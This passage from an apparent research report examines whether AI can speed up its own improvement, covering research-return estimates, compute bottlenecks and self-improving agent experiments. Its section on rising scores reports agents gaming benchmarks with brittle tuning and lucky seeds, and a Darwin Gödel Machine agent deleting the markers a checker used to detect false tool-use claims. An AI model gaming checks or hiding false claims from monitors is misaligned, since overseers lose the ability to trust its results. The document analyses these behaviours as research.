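| SAT solvers (programs that check whether logical conditions can all hold) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under simple constraints) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

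All four central estimates are above 1 and well above the figure for the economy, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes returns below 1. With so little data, the results also depend on the initial assumptions. The range of returns assumed before looking at any data was 0.03 to 37.5.

### Estimates for AI

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collects efficiency measurements from several areas of AI. OpenAI calculated that the computing power needed to train an image recognition system to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. In rougher studies over shorter periods, efficiency doubled every four to six months for translation, every four months for the game of Go and every 25 days for the video game Dota.

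For language models, Forethought starts from estimates that training efficiency doubled about every eight months and that the cost of running a model of fixed quality halved about every four months. The first estimate leaves out improvements made after the main training run, and the second includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, so Forethought uses an efficiency doubling time of six months, midway between the two. It concludes that efficiency has probably grown faster than the research effort behind it. The resulting range for the returns is 1 to 4, according to Tadepalli's comparison of published estimates.

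People tend to measure efficiency in fields that are advancing, which may bias this kind of evidence upwards. Forethought also cites a survey of algorithms, most of them outside AI, in which close to half of the algorithm families had barely improved over several decades. But efficiency figures understate progress by leaving out new abilities, which Forethought argues have mattered more for AI's usefulness than more efficient versions of old ones.

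*How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), a later Forethought report by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, used computer vision data to narrow the central estimate to 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) got a similar 1.26 for computer vision, but 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21.

Tadepalli estimates the returns to research on language models at 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. He divides the logarithm of yearly efficiency growth (about 2.5 times) by the logarithm of yearly growth in AI companies' staff (about 2.4 times). He counts only staff as research effort, although the companies were also buying many more chips for experiments. If those chips contributed to the progress, total effort grew faster or slower than staff did, and the returns would be lower or higher than he estimates.

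His model also requires returns above 1 on capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. He estimates these returns from METR's time horizon, which doubled about every 131 days from 2023. He attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. From the lengths of the 96 tasks in METR's test, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research work left to people. This gives an estimate of 3.45 for capability returns, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

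This figure depends heavily on METR's choice of tasks. If real research contains more very long tasks than the test does, each doubling of the horizon automates less of what remains. Efficiency has the lower returns in 80 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, and both kinds of returns exceed 1 in 49 per cent. He warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for each input.

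### How fast AI algorithms are improving

Efficiency growth is the most uncertain input in these simulations. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest growth and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli finds that learning the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the result, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together.

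Cunningham and colleagues collect most of the current estimates of this rate, and Tadepalli adds one for the cost of running models. The last column below converts each estimate into returns by assuming, as Cunningham and colleagues do, that research effort triples every year.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied returns |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
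| Pretraining at the largest scale | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.0 |
| Running a model at a fixed test score | 3.2 times | 1.1 |
| All of training, estimate from 2025 | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All of training, estimate from 2026 | 10 times | 2.1 |

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. Companies then train the model further to follow instructions, write code and reason through problems, and they have found large improvements in this later stage. An estimate that covers only pretraining leaves out those improvements, which partly explains why the estimates for all of training are higher.

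The cost of running a model can also fall at a different rate from the cost of training one. The number of AI researchers a company can run on its chips depends on the running cost. The estimate of 3.2 times a year comes from the prices of models that anyone can download, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The price series is short and covers few models, and the estimate's 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 6.8 times a year.

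The estimates also differ because nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers usually measure how much better models have become, subtract the improvement they would expect from extra computing power, and attribute the rest to better algorithms, much as economists estimate total factor productivity. Any error in the computing figures becomes an error in the estimate of algorithmic progress. Since 2024, companies have published little about the computing power used for their models, and this is the period that matters most for judging whether AI is now accelerating its own improvement.

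### Gains that appear only in large training runs

The first two rows of the table come from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues. They retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations, and found that algorithms had improved faster for large training runs than for small ones.

Suppose that a new model design saves 10 per cent of the computing power in a small run and 90 per cent in a run a thousand times larger. A company adopts the design and spends several years scaling up to the larger size. By the end, it will measure a tenfold gain in efficiency, even if its researchers found nothing after the first year. The rest of the gain came from buying chips, without which the saving would have stayed at 10 per cent.

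Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case. In the usual model, capability equals algorithmic efficiency times training compute. They replace it with:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Suppose automated researchers then make the algorithms ten times better. Capability would also rise tenfold in the usual model, but in this one it stays at 10,000 until the company gets more compute. With a fixed stock of chips, the researchers could work faster every year without producing a more capable AI system.

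Real progress is less extreme than this, since Gundlach and colleagues also found gains at small scale. But if progress on fixed hardware continued only at their small-scale rate of 1.5 times a year, the implied returns would be about 0.4, far too low for self-sustaining acceleration.

However, companies may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have large runs. A researcher in 2015 had little reason to look for a method that would pay off only at a scale nobody could afford, and no way to check that it worked. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that if the supply of chips stopped growing, human or AI researchers would look for methods that make better use of smaller runs, as university laboratories already do. How much they would find is unknown, because training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and modern AI has had no long period of fixed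 hardware from which to estimate it.

### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

A shortage of chips would limit experiments as well as final training runs, unless AI researchers could make up for it by thinking harder about which experiments to run.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily research labour and experimental compute replace each other. They used the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per researcher when researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute. If the elasticity is above 1, extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, whichever input is scarce eventually limits progress.

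They collected wages, staff numbers, chip prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and the companies responded by using far more compute per researcher. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58, which would mean that one can easily replace the other.

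The estimate changes if researchers need a number of experiments close in size to the company's largest models, rather than a fixed quantity of compute. Chips became cheaper, but the largest models grew so fast that the price of each such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still gave experiments a growing share of their budgets, which suggests that they couldn't use researchers instead. Under this assumption, the estimate is −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra research labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

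The same spending records support opposite conclusions, depending on whether the price of an experiment fell or rose. If it fell, the usual condition on the returns to research applies. If it rose, acceleration on fixed chips requires ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. That would mean a fixed number of human researchers could have started an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

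Neither estimate is solid. The companies don't publish their experimental compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of large experiments each company could run is constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. When they calculated the price of compute in another way, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, though too close to distinguish from it.

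There is some reason to prefer the second version, which accounts for the size of training runs. If counting raw compute were enough, accounting for their size shouldn't change the answer, but it changes it completely. Gundlach and colleagues' finding also gives this version some support, since a small experiment can miss an innovation that helps only at large scale.

Forethought is more optimistic, because better algorithms have also reduced the compute that experiments need. If training a model of a given ability takes half the compute, a company can train twice as many of them on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu assume that this doesn't help, because the company will use the same improvements to make its best model more capable, and experiments will then have to use comparably capable models. They and Forethought disagree about whether experiments on a model like last year's best still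 reliably predict results on this year's. If AI systems became steadily better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments, the same chips would support a growing number of useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu include such predictions in their model but treat researchers' skill at making them as fixed.

### Better data or better algorithms

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually include all gains that computing power doesn't explain, including those from better training data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data accounts for most of the gains. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of his argument, companies have become much better at filtering pretraining text and spend heavily on data for the later stages of training.

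Filtering out bad text seems to give a one-off boost, because a company can do it only once. Data for later training may be easier to keep producing. Much of it now comes from reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with a way to score the model's attempts, and AI systems could help build these environments.

If Millidge is right, estimates that leave out spending on data probably exaggerate the returns to research. For example, if a company's models improve partly because it buys more worked examples from human experts each year, these estimates include the improvement in efficiency growth but leave the spending on experts out of research effort. Almost nothing is public about how much AI companies spend on data, so the size of this error is unknown.

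In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues reach the more hopeful conclusion that most algorithmic progress has been "data-augmenting", meaning that it has the same effect as having more data. If methods keep getting more out of the same text, a limited supply of text need not stop progress. Gundlach and colleagues' approach can test Millidge's claim more directly. When researchers retrain an old model on the same data with one innovation added, any gain must come from that innovation.

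The disagreement may also come from looking at different periods. Ho and colleagues measured pretraining in models from 2012 to 2023, while much of the recent progress has come from later stages of training, where companies make or buy data for particular skills. Data could have contributed modestly to progress in the earlier period and much more since.

### How strong the loop is now

All these estimates describe how research effort turns into better algorithms. To judge the present loop, one also has to know how much better algorithms improve the models, and how much better models improve the research. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the three:

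loop strength = returns to research × gain in research per unit of capability × gain in capability per unit of efficiency

The loop sustains its own acceleration if the result is above 1.

They use 1 for the returns, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the last term, based on the relationship between training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A value of 6.5 means that doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, which may not be true if many algorithmic gains depend on scale.

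The middle term, how much each additional point raises research productivity, is hard to estimate, but the value needed for the loop to sustain itself can be calculated. With returns of 1, research effort has to double for each doubling of efficiency. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, so each point has to increase research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from one to the other would have had to make Anthropic's research as a whole about 15 per cent more productive.

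For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues look at the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Research effort would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

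Even the 9 per cent figure is generous, because it assumes that the engineers' own estimate is accurate and that a gain on their tasks is an equal gain across all research. But it is an average, and the gain per point seems to be rising. If the uplift went from 1 to 2 over the first 12 points and from 2 to 4 over the last four, the recent gain would be about 19 per cent per point, enough to pass the threshold. No published data show when the uplift occurred.

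Another way to estimate the middle term uses spending. Cunningham and colleagues draw on a 2023 study of how far extra inference compute can substitute for a better model. The study implies that, for AI researchers, one more ECI point is worth about the same as 15 to 30 per cent more inference compute. For the loop to sustain itself, inference would have to account for about half of all research spending at the upper figure, and all of it at the lower. The companies don't publish this share. It was probably small until recently, but OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months.

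### Why one estimate of the gap is so much larger

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He acknowledges that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

With Cunningham and colleagues' generous figures, the loop has a strength of 0.56 and would need to be 1.8 times as strong to reach 1. Naam's claim implies a strength between 0.1 and 0.2. His chart of the loop's strength refers to the same model, so the difference probably comes from the numbers put into it. The next table shows how much a few changes to those numbers would affect the result.

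| Assumption | Research gain per ECI point | Loop strength | How much stronger it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold uplift in all research | 9% | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
| Twofold uplift in all research | 4% | 0.28 | 3.6 times |
| Fourfold uplift in labour only | 3% | 0.19 | 5.3 times |
| 1.4-fold uplift in all research | 2% | 0.14 | 7.3 times |
| Twofold uplift in labour only | 1.4% | 0.09 | 10.7 times |
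| Fourfold uplift in all research, with algorithms improving tenfold a year | 9% | 1.18 | already strong enough |

The uplifts of 1.4 and 2 are the ends of the range that technical workers reported in a 2026 METR survey. The labour-only rows use an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If a company spends its budget sensibly, that share indicates how much labour contributes to research, so making its staff four times as productive would make research as a whole only about 1.6 times as productive.

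One can therefore reach Naam's range without being pessimistic about algorithms or future AI, either by accepting the engineers' fourfold uplift but applying it only to labour, or by using the lower end of METR's survey. Both adjustments are reasonable, and they suggest that the present loop is weaker than 9 per cent per point implies. Naam's own reasons may be different. He also argues that better AI may be needed just to maintain the current pace, and that real-world research is harder than the benchmarks.

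The last row shows how easily the conclusion can change. It keeps the generous uplift but uses the highest estimate of algorithmic progress, which raises the returns to about 2.1. This figure assumes research effort was still only tripling each year. If effort has grown faster, as OpenAI's hundredfold increase suggests, the returns would be lower.

Both estimates also describe a loop in which people still do much of the research. As AI takes over more of the work, labour productivity would depend more on the models, and each point could raise it by much more. A loop that is five times too weak today could then become strong enough, even if ideas keep getting harder to find at the same rate.

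### The measurements and experiments that companies could provide

AI companies already have much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the amount of compute used to train models released since 2024, so that outsiders can estimate algorithmic progress properly. The researchers would also like efficiency measurements at several scales, which would show how much of the progress would remain if training runs stopped growing. Tadepalli likewise thinks the most valuable thing to measure is the rate of efficiency progress and how it responds to research effort.

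Measuring research effort would require knowing how companies divide their spending between staff, experiments, inference and data, and how quickly each is growing. Staff figures should separate researchers from engineers and senior people from junior ones. Total spending would also help, but only with a price index, because compute gets cheaper every year while salaries don't.

The spending records couldn't settle whether labour can replace experiments, so Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies test this directly. A company could randomly vary how much staff and compute its teams get, then compare their progress. This would be expensive, though less so with AI labour in place of people. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If they expected a small speedup from either alone but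 a large one from both, that would suggest a bottleneck.

To measure how better models affect research, they propose randomised trials in which researchers work with more or less capable models. Comparing models several ECI points apart would probably be easiest, since a difference of 15 per cent would be hard to detect among projects that vary so much. The trials would also have to measure finished research, because relying on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them made the fourfold figure so hard to interpret.

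They also want to see how AI agents perform on real problems in training a language model, with results for each amount spent on agents, on people and on both together. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials too. Companies would have to repeat the measurements as their models improve, because the gain in research per point is unlikely to stay the same.

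## Experiments with systems that improve their own code or training

Since 2023, several groups have built programs that change AI software, test the result and keep the changes that work, without a person approving each step. All of them leave something fixed, most often the underlying language model. Each system's value as evidence about self-improvement depends on what it could change, how it scored its changes, and whether its gains grew or shrank during the run.

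### Agents that rewrite their own software

A language model's scaffolding is the software around it that directs its work. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) was an early attempt to make scaffolding improve itself. It begins with a short program, called an improver, that prompts a language model for better versions of a piece of code and returns the best one. The improver is also code, so it can take itself as input. Its score is how much it improves solutions to other tasks, on the assumption that a program good at improving other code will be good at improving itself. The language model never changes. With GPT-4, later improvers performed better than the first one, but with the weaker GPT-3.5 they got worse.

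Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied the idea to a complete coding agent, using tests instead of the proofs that Schmidhuber's original machine required. They started with a deliberately simple agent, which consisted of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands, and a tool for viewing and editing files.

The system keeps an archive of the working agents it has produced. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent can be picked. The parent reads the logs of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code, which creates a new agent. The new agent tries ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it enters the archive and goes on to 50 more tasks, and the strongest agents get another 140. An agent may enter the archive with a lower score than its parent,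 because a change that lowers the score may make a later improvement possible.

Over 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in open-source Python projects. The agents had given themselves a tool that edits part of a file instead of replacing all of it. They had also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one. The final agent roughly matched the best open-source agent designed by people, but not the best commercial ones.

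To see whether the new scaffolding suited only one model, Zhang and colleagues put other models inside it.

| Model | Original scaffolding | Evolved scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The newer Claude did no better than the older one in the original scaffolding, but it did much better in the evolved version. Improving one part of a system can therefore help more after another part improves, and a self-improving loop needs this kind of interaction.

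Some of the recorded progress was luck. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used to select agents. On the full benchmark it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent, a gain nearly a third smaller. The SWE-bench score comes from up to 200 tasks and probably owes less to luck, but passing the tests is a lenient standard. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would reject about half of the passing SWE-bench solutions written by recent agents.

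Zhang and colleagues also ran two weakened versions of the system. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, so the agents could get better at coding but the one modifying them stayed the same. Gains soon tapered off, which is the best evidence in the paper that the agents' improvements fed back into their ability to improve. The other version had no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so one bad edit held back every later agent. In the full system, the line that led to the best agent included two drops in score, at rounds 4 and 56.

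### What the successors changed

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours agents with high coding scores as parents, on the assumption that they will also produce good successors. In work on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, researchers found that an agent's score often doesn't match the quality of its successors. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that this system instead judges an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. An agent with a mediocre score can then remain a favoured parent if its descendants do well. This measure is closer to what self-improvement requires, but it takes longer to obtain because the descendants have to be created first.

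The same survey describes Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its scaffolding, especially its tools, while working on a software task, and so avoids the long search beforehand. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes agents that share their experience with one another, and presents this as a form of open-ended self-improvement.

People wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, and its agents could not change them. Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits them with gains across several domains and calls them fully open-ended. That description seems too strong, because both systems still rely on a language model they don't retrain. Better scaffolding can improve a model's results, but a model that can't recognise a good idea will still miss it when given more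 chances to choose.

### A fast component in a large machine

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, improves code that people give it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores new versions. AlphaEvolve takes earlier programs from a database, uses language models to modify them, and scores the results with the evaluator. The best correct programs go back into the database, and the system keeps some variety among them so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early. The models and the evaluator stay fixed during the search.

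One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel, a low-level routine that does part of the arithmetic in training Google's Gemini models. Gemini also powers AlphaEvolve, so the system was speeding up the training of its own successors. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, cite a 23 per cent speed-up of the kernel. The AlphaEvolve team reported that this shortened Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

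A 23 per cent speed-up removes about 19 per cent of the kernel's running time. Since this cut total training time by only about 1 per cent, the kernel must have taken up about a twentieth of it. Even reducing the kernel's running time to zero would have saved only about 5 per cent. This is an example of the temporary spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect when AI improves one component of many.

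A 1 per cent saving is worth a lot of money to a company that trains very large models, but it is a small contribution to algorithmic progress. If efficiency doubles every nine months, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, it rises by 1 per cent about every four days. AlphaEvolve would need about 70 such savings, each on top of the last, to double efficiency once. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's computing power. That gain came from using existing chips more fully, which can be repeated only a limited number of times.

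### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave a coding agent control of a small training program and let it run for about two days. The agent could change the model's design, the training loop and all the settings, but not the data or the scoring code. Each trial trained a small language model for five minutes, and the agent kept a change if the model then predicted unseen text better.

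Karpathy, quoted by Cunningham and Shetty, said the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Fortune (2026) reported that he then applied all 20 to a larger model and cut its training time by 11 per cent. He said the changes were real improvements that he had missed when tuning the program by hand, but were not yet groundbreaking research. Most of them adjusted existing settings.

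The leaderboard for *nanochat*, the project Karpathy was trying to speed up, records how long eight chips take to train a model as good as GPT-2. Between 29 January and 4 March, people cut that time from 3.04 hours to 2.02, mostly by switching to a better dataset, which alone reduced it by 27 per cent. The agent's 20 changes then reduced it by another 11 per cent, to about 1.8 hours.

Karpathy ran a second round after telling the agent to look for ideas in another project that people had already optimised heavily. The agent made some changes to the model's design and did more tuning, and the time fell from 1.8 hours to 1.65. This reduction of about 8 per cent was a little smaller than the first round's, even with the human hint.

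Critics called the method an expensive way to tune settings, which older search programs already do. Karpathy replied that those programs only search among options somebody has listed, while his agent can write any code and learn from each result. The second round partly supports him. Another criticism is harder to answer: five-minute runs favour changes that help early in training, which may do nothing for a longer run. The test on a larger model only partly answers this, since that model was still small.

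The self-improvement loop was also incomplete, because the agent improved the training of a model far weaker than itself, and nothing it found made the agent better.

### What agents add to a well-optimised program

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy in the least time on eight chips. Contestants cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026. Because so many people have already looked for improvements, an AI agent can't do well just by applying standard tricks.

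METR (2026) used the contest to compare agents with people at equal cost. It interviewed two leading contributors and estimated that people now need about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1 per cent gain in speed. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of experiments. The agents started from a record set in March 2026 and could rewrite the training program and run trials on 32 chips, but the target accuracy stayed fixed.

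GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested their final programs. GPT-5.5 achieved a real speed-up of about 1 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. At METR's rate for human progress, Opus 4.8's speed-up equals about 24 hours of skilled work. The contest's maintainer judged that only about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up, and half of GPT-5.5's, came from changes worth adopting.

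METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget above which people achieve more than the agent for the same money. For Opus 4.8 this was $3,300. The figure is sensitive to the cost of human work. If people need $1,000 to achieve a 1 per cent gain, the horizon falls to $120, and if they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400. METR also thinks its setup wasted money on experiments, though cheaper experiments would probably not have raised the largest speed-up the agents reached.

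A result about human contributors is more encouraging for self-improvement. As they cut the record from three minutes to a minute and a half, each 1 per cent gain took about the same amount of work. In the Jones-based growth equation, β was close to zero, meaning that ideas were not getting harder to find. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and its figures rely on contributors' memories and an AI system's guesses about how long each change took.

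Other agents have made more progress in a related contest that counts training steps instead of time and lets contestants change only the method of updating the weights and a few settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that about 10,000 training runs over two weeks cut the number of steps from a human baseline of 2,990 to 2,930. In another of the company's tests, agents started from 3,290 steps and tried to approach a human record of 2,600. The table uses Prime Intellect's results to compare each agent's first day with the rest of its run.

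| Model | Steps saved on day 1 | Average saved per day afterwards | Length of run | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 280 | 37 | 8.7 days | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 245 | 66 | 2.9 days | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 110 | 81 | 3.0 days | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 130 | 23 | 6.1 days | 36% |

Newer models got much closer to the human record, but every agent slowed down after its first day. Some of the difference between models may come from memorizing the speedrun's records, which are public. When METR started agents from an older record, it found signs that the models' training data included the records.

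### Why automated search runs dry

If an agent can find a week's worth of improvements for a few hundred dollars, a company might expect to get two weeks' worth by running it twice. Cunningham and Shetty explain why it usually can't. They compare improvements to apples on a tree. People can eventually reach all of them, while an agent picks faster but can reach only the low ones. In their model,

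share of apples left = λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ (lambda) is the share of apples within the agent's reach, and is unrelated to the λ in the Jones equation. The variables x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are how fast each finds apples per unit of spending. The first term covers the low apples, which both people and agents can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can reach.

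For example, we can assume that the agent reaches 40 per cent of the apples and picks five times as fast as people for the same money, with r_H = 1.

| Spending | Apples left, agent only | Apples left, people only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 61% |
| 1 | 60% | 37% |
| 2 | 60% | 14% |

The agent leads at first, but stops at 60 per cent however much anyone spends on it. The best plan is to spend about 0.2 on the agent and the rest on people. With a total budget of 1, this leaves 34 per cent of the apples instead of 37, which people alone would need a budget of 1.09 to match. With a budget of 10, the agent still adds the equivalent of only about 0.09 to the budget. The saving happens once, and people then carry on at the same percentage rate as before.

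If Cunningham and Shetty are right, each new generation of AI produces a jump in progress by finding improvements that its predecessors couldn't. Progress then returns to the human pace, whereas in other theoretical models better AI speeds up research permanently. Frequent releases could make the jumps look like smooth acceleration.

The model still allows for self-sustaining acceleration, because each improvement found in AI research makes the next AI system better, so it can find harder improvements. The process keeps going if doubling a system's time horizon leads, without human help, to more than one further doubling in the next generation. Whether it does depends on how many improvements there are at each level of difficulty. Nobody knows that distribution for AI research, and it probably differs between parts of the work. Cunningham and Shetty expect many easy improvements in prompts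 and scaffolding, where trials take few resources, and fewer in pretraining.

The contributions to the speedrun fit this picture. Two patches made by AI systems cut training time by 1.2 and 0.9 per cent by using faster library routines and combining steps. Muon, a method of updating a model's weights that people invented during the contest, cut it by 21 per cent, and several companies have since used it in far larger models. However, METR's newest agents kept finding small gains as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, rather than reaching a limit. Cunningham and Shetty also leave out people working with AI help, and they acknowledge that a human discovery can make new improvements possible for an agent to find.

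### Training a model on what it writes

Most of these systems don't change the language model's weights. An exception is TTT-Discover, which trains the model on a problem while trying to solve it. Cunningham and Shetty report that it beat the best human version of one chip routine by more than 15 per cent. The more general approach is to train a model on data it has written itself. This can make the model worse or better, depending on what happens to the data before training.

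Models tend to get worse when each generation is trained on the unaltered output of the last. If a fact appears on average in one of every thousand sentences a model writes, a sample of a thousand sentences has a 37 per cent chance of omitting it. A new model trained only on a sample without the fact can't learn it, and neither can its successors. Rare material disappears first, and each generation also copies the mistakes of the last. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) reports this decline in a small language model, with each generation trained on text from the one before.

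Earlier experiments on model collapse had mostly replaced the original data with model-generated text at each step. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) added the generated text to the original data instead, and the errors stopped accumulating. Companies can therefore avoid collapse by continuing to include human text in the training data. This keeps a model from getting worse but doesn't make it better, since a model can't learn much from a random sample of its own output.

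A model can improve by training on its own solutions if an automatic check identifies the correct ones. For example, if a model solves a type of mathematics problem three times in ten, it can write ten solutions, and a program can compare each final answer with the correct one. Training on only the three or so that match teaches the model to solve such problems more often. The check provides the new information, because it distinguishes right from wrong when the model can't reliably do so.

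Singh and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Beyond Human Data* and got better results than from training on solutions written by people. Further rounds kept improving the model in mathematics, but in programming most of the gain came in the first round, and later rounds made the model worse. Without an outside check, a model has to grade its own answers. Song and colleagues (2024) found in *Mind the Gap* that this works only while the model is better at judging answers than at writing them, and that this advantage usually runs out after two or three rounds.

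More recently, researchers have reached different conclusions about whether training on problems with checkable answers gives models new abilities. Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after such training. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given hundreds. This suggests that training had made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model for much longer and reported that it solved problems the original model never solved, even with many attempts. So some training of this kind probably creates new abilities, at least when it is long and the tasks are varied.

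Games are the most favourable case for self-improvement because the rules determine who won. In 2017, the Go program AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and became far stronger than any person by playing against itself. Its rating rose steeply at first and then much more slowly.

### When the score rises and the ability does not

All these systems keep changes that raise a score, including those that raise it for the wrong reason. In METR's NanoGPT runs, some agents wrote code that stopped training as soon as the model reached the target accuracy, or switched off part of the training when the model was very close to it. These edits met the target on that exact setup, but would probably have failed after any small change to the program. The maintainer considered some of the underlying techniques reasonable but rejected the versions tuned so closely to the target.

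Karpathy's agent kept some changes to the random seed, the number that determines the chance events in a training run. A new seed can produce a slightly better model once, but it doesn't improve the method. The same effect, picking the luckiest of many variants, explains why GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to progress in METR's runs when they had not.

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop its agents from claiming to have used tools that they had not used. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program used to detect false claims, so the claims could continue undetected.

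Although Karpathy's design prevented the agent from tampering with the scoring code, the agent could still raise its score through narrow tuning or luck. Fresh tests expose lucky gains, but in METR's runs a person had to read the code to tell a brittle trick from a useful technique. A system running for years without such a person would need another way to make that judgement, or it would pass false gains on to every later generation.

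### A rising level, but not yet a rising rate

These experiments show that a system can improve its own performance, sometimes by a lot, but none has shown a rate of improvement that keeps rising on fixed resources. Where early and late gains can be compared, the late ones are usually smaller. Karpathy's second round gained less than his first, Prime Intellect's agents made slower progress after a day, and self-graded training tends to stop helping after a few rounds.

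The strongest evidence on the other side comes from comparing the Darwin Gödel Machine with a version in which the agent making the modifications never changed. The full system kept improving after the fixed version's gains had tapered off, so better agents seem to have been better at making agents. This is feedback, but its k could still have been well below 1.

The large differences between generations of models are weaker evidence that AI can accelerate its own improvement than they look. Opus 4.8 found improvements to NanoGPT where Opus 4.1 found none, and Fable 5 went further than either Opus model on the related contest. But companies built those newer models with human researchers and a growing supply of chips, and no experiment separates the contribution of earlier models from these other factors.

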